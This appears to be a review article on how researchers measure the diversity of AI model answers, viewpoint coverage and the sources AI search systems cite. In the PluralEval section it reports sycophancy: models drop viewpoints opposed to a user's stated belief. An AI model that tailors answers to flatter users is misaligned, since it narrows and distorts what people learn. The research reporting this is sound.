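### From answers to groups of claims

The researchers chose 155 topics. Some were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the rest were people, events and traditions from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall. They inserted each topic into 200 prompt templates based on real requests to ChatGPT for help with writing, leaving out requests for creative work such as songs. They sent the prompts to 27 models from OpenAI, Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). Each model answered each prompt once without added text and once with passages from web pages, which gave 1.7 million answers.

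A language model split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million claims, or about 40 per answer. The software grouped claims that implied each other, checking each new claim only against the six earlier ones with the most similar embeddings. Embeddings alone would have been too crude, since the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not have a similarity of 0.94.

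The score for each topic is the effective number of claims, calculated as the order-1 Hill number of the groups, at equal sample coverage where possible. The score pools all 200 answers, so it doesn't show how many different claims one user reads.

### How errors would move the score

Two people rated samples of the claims split from the text and of the groups those claims were sorted into. Wright and colleagues then had a language model rate thousands more, and its ratings correlated moderately well with the human ones. The claims scored 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text, and the splitting missed an average of 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage. Another prompt missed only 0.06, but its claims were slightly less faithful. The groups scored just over 4 out of 5 for cohesion, where 4 means that most claims in a group share a piece of information.

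Every score is too low if the splitting tends to miss rare details or if groups mix different claims. Wrongly leaving claims out of a group, which happened to about 14% of the similar claims checked, can make a score much too high. Suppose a model makes 10 different claims, 100 times each, and the software wrongly treats a tenth of these statements as new claims. The effective number rises from 10 to 17.4. For a model that makes 100 different claims, 10 times each, the same error rate raises it from 100 to 138. The second model is ten times as diverse as the first but appears only about eight times as diverse.

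The grouping rule is also strict. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" count as two claims, because the first doesn't imply the second. A model that varies its level of detail can therefore score higher without adding much information. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such partial overlap. If newer models write in more detail, some of their higher scores may come from this rule.

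### Newer models, retrieval and size

Diversity rose across generations in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times GPT-4o's average. The web search still scored higher, at 3,110.

When the researchers measured the same answers by average embedding similarity, as *Artificial Hivemind* did, most of the improvement over time disappeared, and so did the effects of retrieval and model size. GPT-5's answers still measured as more diverse than GPT-4o's.

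Giving a model retrieved web pages raised its score from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600 on average. The gain was larger for topics from countries with more diverse search results (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. They warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the web.

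Smaller models made more diverse claims than larger ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910, small models about 220 higher than that, and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so draw on the same material more often.

Errors are another possible explanation, because the score doesn't check whether claims are true. A model that gives five different birth years for Nelson Mandela scores as more diverse than one that always gives the right year. The researchers accept that diversity needs to be considered alongside factuality. Small models generally make more mistakes, which may explain some of their advantage. Errors are less likely to explain the gains from retrieval or newer models, since both usually reduce them.

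For eight countries, the study also matched claims that models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were significantly better represented for five countries, and the local-language articles for none. The study's design partly explains this, because the prompts were in English and every topic had to have a reasonably developed English article. Still, the result shows that someone who asks in English may miss much of what people in the country have written.

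### Is a web search a fair baseline?

The real gap between GPT-5 and a web search is probably larger than these figures suggest. The researchers searched only for the name of each topic and used at most 40 results, whereas a person could try more specific searches. The sample of web pages also had low coverage. Where coverage was below the level used to compare the models, the researchers had to use the sample unadjusted, which put search at a disadvantage.

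However, the search sample contained more text than the model answers. The pages averaged 12,836 tokens, so 40 pages contain about 513,000 tokens, while 200 answers of at most 2,100 tokens each contain at most 420,000.

A more serious problem is that the baseline compares many authors with one model, as the *New York Times* newsroom comparison did. Few people read 40 pages or send 200 prompts about one topic, but the comparison is still reasonable for someone choosing between an assistant and a search engine, because choosing the assistant means giving up the web's many authors. However, it can't show that a model writes less varied text than a single person does.

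Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, each with short essays by invited contributors, and had five models from different companies write essays on the same questions. They then compared the main arguments in samples of up to five human essays and the same number of model essays. Of the human writers' arguments, 65.3% were unlike any other in the sample, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a comparison using longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% for the human writers and 18.4% for the models.

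One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models defended basic hygiene and criticised excess. Only two of the nine human writers took this position. Other human writers discussed religious purification, cultural differences and the history of advertising.

Asking a model for varied essays made its arguments much less repetitive, but a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments the human writers made.

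Editors have good reason to invite debate contributors who disagree, so a random group of writers would probably have repeated one another more. The comparison also relied on a language model to judge which arguments matched, although the model agreed well with human judges on whether two arguments overlapped substantially. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap as large as 65% to 3%.

### Counting only valid answers

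Kirsten and colleagues avoided rewarding errors by counting only valid answers. For their test on well-known members of six professions, they used Wikipedia's lists as an approximate set of valid answers. They sent ten models six kinds of request for each profession, such as writing a poem or a short article, and repeated each request 100 times.

That makes 6,000 answers per profession, yet they named only 121 of the 4,983 listed composers (2%) and 77 of the 316 women philosophers (24%). The other professions fell in between. When asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. The low coverage is partly expected, because the prompts ask for someone well known and the lists include many obscure people. The study has no human comparison, so it is unclear whether the coverage is unusually low.

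Checking validity matters most when a model has to keep producing new answers. The researchers also asked each model for a new person 100 times, each time listing the names it had already given. For Qwen 2.5, a small model, 71% of the names were invalid. In one answer, it presented Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Without a validity check, these mistakes would have counted as diversity.

Under ordinary prompts, however, Qwen 2.5 gave the most varied valid names of all ten models. The next table shows the average number of different valid people named in ten answers to the same prompt.

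| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.53 (2.5 Flash) | 1.89 (3 Flash) |
| Llama | 3.53 (3.1, 8B) | 1.97 (4 Scout) |
| Qwen | 3.97 (2.5, 3B) | 2.78 (3, 4B) |
| GPT | 2.50 (4o) | 2.17 (5.2) |
| Mistral | 2.92 (7B) | 3.22 (Ministral 3, 8B) |

In four of the five families, the newer model named fewer people. The differences for GPT and Mistral are small enough to be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout is much larger than the older Llama, so size may explain part of its drop. Still, these results show no rise like the one Wright and colleagues found.

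### More facts about fewer people

Wright and colleagues give the model a topic and measure the variety of what it writes, while Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose the person and measure the variety of its choices.

Suppose an older model writes about four physicists and gives 50 different facts about each, while a newer model writes only about Einstein but gives 300 different facts. The number of different claims rises from 200 to 300, even though the newer model covers fewer physicists.

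The first study also uses 200 different requests about one topic, each of which may draw out different material, whereas the second repeats the same request.

Newer models may also be able to give more varied answers than they usually do. Gemini 3 named the fewest people under ordinary prompts, but when the researchers ruled out names it had already used, it produced an average of 88 valid people in 100 rounds, more than any other model.

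### Are different models becoming more alike?

Each model could make more diverse claims while models as a group became more similar. Suppose two models make 100 claims each and share none, for a total of 200 distinct claims. Their successors make 150 each and share 75. The total rises to 225, but the second model now adds only 75 claims to the first one's, down from 100.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared those from different companies that came out at around the same time. The average distance between the embeddings of two models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

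These distances can't show whether the models converged in their ideas or in their writing style, and there is evidence that their writing has become more uniform. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with human news writing. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary, while the human text remained stable.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, which remove most differences of style. The models had to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees, and in a separate prompt to pick any word. Each model answered every prompt eight times. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". Newer models in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families tended to give more conventional answers, but several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no clear trend across the major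 providers after separating small models from flagship ones.

Many newer models reason before they reply, which may be one cause of conventional answers. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 answered more conventionally with it on.

Parikh also compared the models' answers with those of American students from about 2004. With one answer counted per model and one per person in 14 categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. This is fairer than comparing one model with many people, though the students had listed as many examples as they could and only each student's first answer was counted.

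### What happens when models learn from one another?

Some researchers fear that AI could gradually narrow what people know, a process they call knowledge collapse. A related problem is model collapse, in which models get worse after repeated training on AI-written text. Companies train new models partly on web pages, some of which are now written by other models, so rare knowledge could be lost a little at a time.

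Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this process with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group and trained each on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

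A single model did best at first, because it had all the real text to learn from, but it soon deteriorated. The group of 16 started badly and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The best group size increased as the researchers included more rounds, even when they replaced a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in every round.

Hodel and West think that different models help because each can learn something from text that the others wrote. But each model in a larger group also trains on less text, which is an advantage once most of that text is poor. The design therefore doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of less exposure to bad data.

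The simulation is a weak guide to what will happen to today's models. Its models had 124 million to 355 million parameters, while leading models probably have thousands of times as many. Developers can also filter their training data and add new human writing, whereas the simulated models learned mostly or entirely from AI-written text after the first round. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it can't show which claims disappeared. The test text also stayed the same throughout, although human knowledge changes over time.

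Even in the simulation, adding a second model did not prevent the decline when the two models were identical and trained on the same text. Leading developers train on heavily overlapping parts of the web, so their models may protect against the decline less than you would expect from their number.

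## Do answers represent the viewpoints people hold?

The evidence so far suggests that answers represent only some of the viewpoints people hold. When a sample of Americans judged answers from eight models released in late 2024 and early 2025, the average model represented about 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Most of the measures described so far couldn't have produced that figure, because they count what an answer contains. An answer that gives five reasons to raise the minimum wage contains many claims but omits the view of people who oppose raising it. To find out whose views an answer leaves out, researchers need a list of the viewpoints people hold on the question, called a reference set, and a rule for deciding whether the answer covers each one. Viewpoint coverage is the share of the reference set that the answer covers.

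### Asking the people who hold each view

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, OvertonBench, which is built from the judgements of 1,208 people in the United States. The sample matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, of which 15 were about politics and 45 about personal values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants. They also rated how well the answer from each of eight models represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

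Software grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint, so nobody had to draw up categories or rely on embeddings to separate opposite opinions. The political questions had 9.6 groups on average and the others 7.1. When participants voted on statements, they agreed with 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups are distinct but overlap a good deal.

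A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. For one question,

Coverage = (1/|W|) Σ c(y)

where W is the set of viewpoints, |W| is how many there are, and c(y) is 1 if viewpoint y is covered and 0 if it isn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version adds up the shares of participants who hold the covered viewpoints, so that missing a rare view costs less than missing a common one.

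Participants held six viewpoints on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that laws should be stricter, held by about 61% of participants, and that some regulation is acceptable but gun rights matter too, held by about 5%. Its coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

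### How much the models covered

The models' scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3 (the paper's summary gives the range as 0.35–0.41). Only Gemma differed significantly from the average.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (if it is the most common) |
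| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

All the models did much better than a hypothetical system that covers a single viewpoint on each question. But on the weighted score, a system that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have beaten every model except DeepSeek V3.

The pooled figure counts a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight answers covered it. It is far higher than any single model's score, so the models must miss different viewpoints, and someone who consulted all eight would find more viewpoints than someone who consulted one. Part of the increase may be luck, because a viewpoint that falls just short of the threshold has eight chances to pass it. Even together, the eight answers missed about 31% of viewpoints.

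The ranking of models depends heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest. On the values questions, DeepSeek V3 ranked first and o4-mini second from last. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found o4-mini to be the most pluralistic model in an earlier version of the study, which had 100 participants and 30 political questions.

### Groups of one and groups of many

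Only about 60 people answered each question, so some viewpoints are based on very few people's answers. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one viewpoint out of four, giving it a coverage of 0.25. That viewpoint included only one participant (1.7%), so the score depended on a single person's rating. Sorensen and colleagues count a view that lacks evidence as reasonable only if it has significant public support, which one participant in 60 can't establish. Small samples can also miss views altogether. If 2% of the population hold a view, there is about a 30% chance that a sample of 60 people will include none of them.

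Large groups have a different problem. The seven answers about gun control probably mentioned the case for stricter laws alongside the opposing case, but none made supporters of stricter laws feel well enough represented to give that answer an average rating of 4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes a high average harder to reach in a big group than in a group of one. OvertonBench therefore measures whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether an answer mentions their position.

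The cut-off of 4 is also a choice. When the researchers tried cut-offs from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the rank correlation with the original order was typically 0.64, so about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

As with the effective number of viewpoints, splitting a category changes the unweighted score. If the software had divided the supporters of stricter gun laws into three groups by their reasons, and all three had felt represented, o4-mini would have covered four of eight viewpoints instead of two of six. Its coverage would have risen from 0.33 to 0.5 with the same answer and participants. The weighted score would have stayed at 0.66, so there is good reason to report both scores.

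### Neutral answers can leave people out

Developers more often aim for political neutrality than for covering the range of viewpoints people hold, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose someone asks an assistant about raising the minimum wage, and it replies that the effects depend on the size of the increase and that experts disagree. Neither party's voters would call that answer biased, but it leaves out the reasons people have for supporting or opposing an increase.

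Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with results from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further towards the Democrats or the Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between coverage and perceived neutrality, because with seven unrelated models a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

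The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that a neutrality score can't substitute for a coverage score. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage of the eight models but ranked second most slanted in Model Slant. Meta reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but the two had almost the same OvertonScore (0.384 and 0.397).

### Can a language model replace the participants?

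Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an automated judge on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and ratings of other models' answers, and asked it to predict the participant's rating of one more answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70-point error from averaging the participant's other ratings.

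The main evidence for the judge's accuracy is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. The researchers calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings with predicted ones, ranking all eight models again, and repeating this for each model in turn. Each ranking therefore still used human ratings for seven of the eight models, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge placed first and the participants placed seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

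The researchers also used the judge to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of any model. No participants rated these models' answers. The judge overestimated Claude's score by 0.10, so the gap between Gemini and the other two is probably real, but the difference between Grok and GPT is too small to mean much.

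### Reddit discussions as the reference set

A cheaper way to build a reference set is to collect opinions people have already published. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on politics, economics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups the ones that match, and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A language model then judges whether the answer being tested expresses each viewpoint.

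Two people checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with the language model judge on 80% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had been too lenient, accepting a subtly different opinion on the same topic. Mundada and colleagues replied to a reviewer that this doesn't affect comparisons, because the same judge scores every model. That holds only if the leniency helps every model equally. A long answer covers more topics than a short one, so it gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match.

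The most important result concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. When a user revealed a belief, the models covered fewer of the viewpoints in the thread, mainly dropping those opposed to the user's. Revealing a belief also made the models worse at judging public opinion. In one test with threads about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 correctly chose the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time after the user had stated a belief.

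Tests with neutral questions, such as OvertonBench, may therefore overstate the range of viewpoints many users get. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more generally that a model could represent every view across its answers to the public while giving each user mostly the view they already hold. Pooling answers would hide this. PluralEval's coverage test pooled several answers to each question, and one reviewer objected that a user normally reads only one.

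### Counting views is harder than recognising them

Comparing answers with a reference set has a practical advantage over counting the viewpoints in them, because language models do the counting poorly. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from the debating site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five times as a Reddit-style comment. It then joined several rewritten opinions into a paragraph and asked 12 models how many different opinions the paragraph contained.

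The best model counted the opinions correctly in 36% of paragraphs. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high. One paragraph had eight passages expressing four opinions, and four of the passages were versions of the complaint that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. The models apparently counted reworded opinions as new ones. An automated count of viewpoints could therefore give an assistant a higher score for repeating the same opinion in different words.

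People found the task hard too. They gave the right number of opinions for only 44% of paragraphs, and on average they were off by about one, no better than the best models.

The same models did much better when they had the list of opinions. The best model correctly identified which Kialo opinion a rewritten passage came from 85% of the time, compared with 91% for people. It mostly confused opinions on the same side, such as the claims that trophy hunting helps conservation and that it benefits local communities. These models are now old, and newer ones may count opinions better, but the comparison favours measures that start from a reference set.

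### Why coverage needs a validity check

An assistant can raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that belong to the reference set:

Coverage = matching viewpoints / viewpoints in the reference set

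Validity = matching viewpoints / viewpoints in the answer

Suppose people hold five positions on the minimum wage. One assistant presents only four of them, so its coverage (the share of people's positions that it presents) is 0.8 and its validity (the share of its presented positions that people hold) is 1. Another presents all five along with five invented positions. Its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5, and a reader can't tell which positions are invented. Researchers have to merge paraphrases before calculating either score so that they count each position only once.

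PluralEval calculates both quantities. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so inventing a position costs a model nothing unless it makes participants feel less represented. (Neither measure deals with false balance.)

Validity scores depend on how complete the reference set is. If the researchers' sample missed a view that 2% of people hold, an answer that includes it will score lower even though the view is real. The matched human samples that Yang and colleagues collected show how large this effect can be. In their task about unusual uses for everyday objects, 90% of the responses in the second human sample were close enough to a reference response to count as valid. The models' responses counted as valid more often (97% at a temperature of 0.3 and 92% at a temperature of 1) because the models kept to common ideas. A sensible target for validity is therefore the score of a new group of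 people, rather than 100%.

### All the views in one answer, or the right mix over many?

OvertonBench measures Overton pluralism, which can be present in a single answer, whereas distributional pluralism depends on the mix of many answers. Training can improve one while making the other worse.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. They asked both versions 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each. The original model mostly answered either yes or no, and its answer often changed from one attempt to the next. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so more consistently. Its answers to the same question shared more words, which earlier studies had interpreted as a loss of diversity, but they were also about 11 times as long as the original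 model's. Diversity within each answer (alpha diversity) had risen, while diversity between answers (beta diversity) had fallen. Lake and colleagues found that most of the material the chat model had left out was unhelpful.

That is encouraging, but a yes-or-no question has only two sides. The questions in OvertonBench have seven to ten viewpoints on average, so an answer can present "both sides" and still leave out most of the viewpoints.

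For open-ended writing, the result can depend on whether researchers count topics or whole perspectives. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by models with reviews people posted on Goodreads. They grouped the sentences in the human reviews into topics, then grouped whole reviews into five perspectives by their mix of topics. The table shows the results when each model wrote reviews in the role of many different invented people.

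| Model | Human topics covered | Human perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 98% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 76% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 50% |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Gemini mentioned almost every topic that human reviewers mention, but it combined the topics in much the same way each time. A separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. The order of the models may not hold elsewhere, because there were only five perspectives and large differences between books. But the gap between models and people is wide for every model. Rarer topics also appeared less often than in human reviews, even when the models covered them.

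A good match to a population's distribution can also hide missing views. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance, the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group, is only 0.1, even though the model omits the view of one person in ten. A distributional score should therefore come with a list of the views the model never gives.

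### Who decides which views count?

The choice of reference set can affect the score on each of these measures more than the choice of model does. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the OvertonScore to medical dilemmas and got an average of 0.86, more than twice the average in OvertonBench. Its reference set was the clinical values at stake in each case. In a case about holding a psychiatric patient, for example, two values favoured one decision and two favoured the other. An answer covered a value just by mentioning it. Mentioning four broad values is much easier than satisfying nine groups of voters, so the higher score isn't evidence that models are more pluralistic about medicine than about politics.

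| Measure | Where the viewpoints come from | When a viewpoint counts as covered |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Participants in the United States | Its holders rate the answer at least 4 on average |
| PluralEval | Reddit comments | A language model finds it in the answers |
| Majer and colleagues (topics) | Goodreads reviews | At least one sentence in the model's reviews falls into the group |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Clinical values | The answer mentions it |

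Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. OvertonBench has a more representative sample, but it collected viewpoints only from people in the United States, although many of its questions about values came from people around the world, including one about recovering a £100 loan from a friend. The share of people who hold a view, such as that children must support their parents, may range from a small group in one country to nearly everyone in another.

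Even a reference set from the right country can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal-sized groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favour of a proposal. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still get the national figure of 50% right. In their survey of research published up to October 2026, they found studies that tested how well models match the opinions of particular countries or social groups, but none that measured how many of a country's or group's viewpoints an answer covers.

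For some questions, the relevant disagreement is between authorities rather than members of the public. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 claims that the database Wikidata marks as disputed and found that none of four models reliably acknowledged the dispute. For these questions, someone has to decide whose authorities to recognise, and a survey of the public can't settle that.

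*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects to any fixed list of reasonable views, because opinions change and a list separates them from the circumstances that produced them. It proposes attaching each view to a social role, so an answer about rent control would explain what tenants, landlords and city officials each expect, and why. This would make the choice of perspectives easier to see, though someone would still have to choose the roles.

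At a minimum, researchers can publish the reference set and show which parts of it each model missed. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing coverage studies for not discussing which topics the models leave out. Two models with a coverage of 0.4 could omit different people. Readers who disagree with the choice of viewpoints can recalculate the score only if the reference set is public.

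## What can a high diversity score hide?

A high diversity score can hide outlets that share an owner or print the same report, AI-written pages, and citations that contribute almost nothing to the answer. It can also hide a language or country whose users get much narrower answers than the average suggests. On settled factual questions, a high score can even be a sign of a bad answer.

### The same report under several names

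News outlets often publish the same text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. It split the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and looked for pairs from different outlets with about 60% or more of their sequences in common. This linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and so missed many near-copies.

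The researchers then sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause:

| Why the articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner and shared articles | 40 |
| One outlet licensed the other's material, or both licensed a third party's | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
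| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from standard text such as login pages, and removing that text barely changed the overall share. The study covers news articles in general, so overlap among the articles AI systems cite could be higher or lower.

Suppose an answer cites ten outlets once each, and four of them carry the same agency report. The Hill number of order 1 is 10 if we count outlets but only 5.7 if we count reports.

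Copies can also affect what a model believes. Metales and his co-authors gave four models false claims about invented people, supported either by one report or by three identical reports from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three copies, and Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. An AI search system that reads several reprints could similarly treat one report as well confirmed. (The test was artificial, since the models had no other evidence about these people.)

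Copying is becoming harder to detect. The text-matching method found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way a newspaper might, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

### Many outlets, one owner

Outlets with the same owner tend to cover the same events even when they don't share text. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (Matter and Widmer, 2026) compared the coverage of thousands of news sites in ten countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.42 for two outlets with the same owner and 0.04 for two with different owners. The same two outlets were also 0.33 more similar when they had a common owner than when they didn't, which suggests that owners aren't just buying outlets that are already alike.

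Still, 0.42 is well below 1, so counting all of an owner's outlets as one source would understate diversity. With a similarity of 0.42 in the Leinster–Cobbold formula, five equally cited outlets with one owner count as about 1.9 sources.

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, grouping outlets by owner raised the HHI of news traffic by a median factor of 1.30. But it isn't always clear who the owner is. Matter and Widmer found that 43% of outlets had more than one ultimate owner, and half of these had at least 71. Concentration was lower among ultimate owners than among immediate owners, probably because so many shareholders each held a small part. Ownership data are also incomplete. *Who Owns Digital News* identified an owner for only 1,653 of the 4,584 news domains that AI systems cited.

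### Assistants that cite their own company

Some assistants often cite sites that belong to their parent company, as Wenxin does with Baidu's publishing platform. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* adds up the citations to all of each company's sites, with the same sites' share on other assistants as the baseline:

| Assistant | Parent company | Citations to the parent's sites | Compared with other assistants |
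|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 times as high |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 times as high |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 times as high |

A plain count of domains wouldn't reveal this. Yuanbao cited 581 different domains, the second-highest number among the six Chinese assistants.

These figures don't prove that the companies deliberately favour their own sites. Baidu, for example, may be able to search its own publishing platform more thoroughly than its rivals can. The effect on the reader is much the same, though, because one company both chooses the sources and publishes many of them.

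### Many outlets, one viewpoint

Researchers sometimes treat a variety of sources as evidence of a variety of viewpoints. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models find information, scores the richness and evenness of the domains they retrieve, on the assumption that a broader range of sources brings a broader range of perspectives. The following made-up example shows how this assumption can fail. Two systems each answer three users who ask whether the voting age should be 16.

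| Answer | Outlets cited | Viewpoints presented |
|---|---|---|
| System X, first | Four national newspapers | Lower it |
| System X, second | Four regional newspapers | Lower it |
| System X, third | Four news websites | Lower it; keep it at 18 |
| System Y, first | A public broadcaster | Lower it; keep it at 18; lower it for local elections only |
| System Y, second | The same broadcaster and an encyclopedia | Lower it; keep it at 18 |
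| System Y, third | The same broadcaster | Lower it; keep it at 18; lower it for local elections only |

X cites 12 different outlets once each, so it gets the highest possible evenness score. Y cites one outlet three times and another once. At order 1, X has 12 effective outlets and Y has 1.75. But X has only 1.75 effective viewpoints, while Y has 2.95.

Scores meant to measure viewpoints directly can also mislead. *More Is Not More* notes that the distance between two embeddings may reflect differences in framing or supporting detail rather than opinion. The researchers had models answer in the role of different people. Describing these people in more detail slightly raised the embedding-based score for most models, but human raters did not notice a wider range of viewpoints.

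Counting sources also doesn't reveal which ones the search missed. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) makes this point about journalists who research stories with AI. An article may cite a good range of sources even though the tool never showed the journalist other important ones.

### Pages that AI wrote

*Synthetic Sources?* examined the pages that four assistants cited in answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 pages, and a detection program called Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-written.

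| Assistant | Gini coefficient of cited domains | AI-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 0.49 | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 14.7% |
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 7.3% |

Copilot had the most even spread of citations and the largest share of AI-written pages, while ChatGPT had the least even spread and the smallest share. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and Perplexity and Gemini don't fit this one. There is still reason to expect it, because the 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. A system that cites more obscure sites will therefore tend to cite more AI-written text.

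The 16% is probably too low. In one test, Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts as AI-written, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

A count of domains treats a site with AI-written pages like any other outlet, even though those pages may not be independent sources. The assistants cited 28 AI-written pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and acknowledges that accuracy is hard. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, but an answer that relies on one is partly a summary of another AI system's summary.

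### What happens between the source and the answer

Even a varied set of good sources can produce a narrow answer if the summary leaves out most of their content. *Answer Bubbles* looked for signs of this in the wording of AI answers. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text that GPT-4o mini wrote without web search. The share was 40% lower with search (1.5%) and 60% lower in Google's AI Overviews (1.0%). Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by less.

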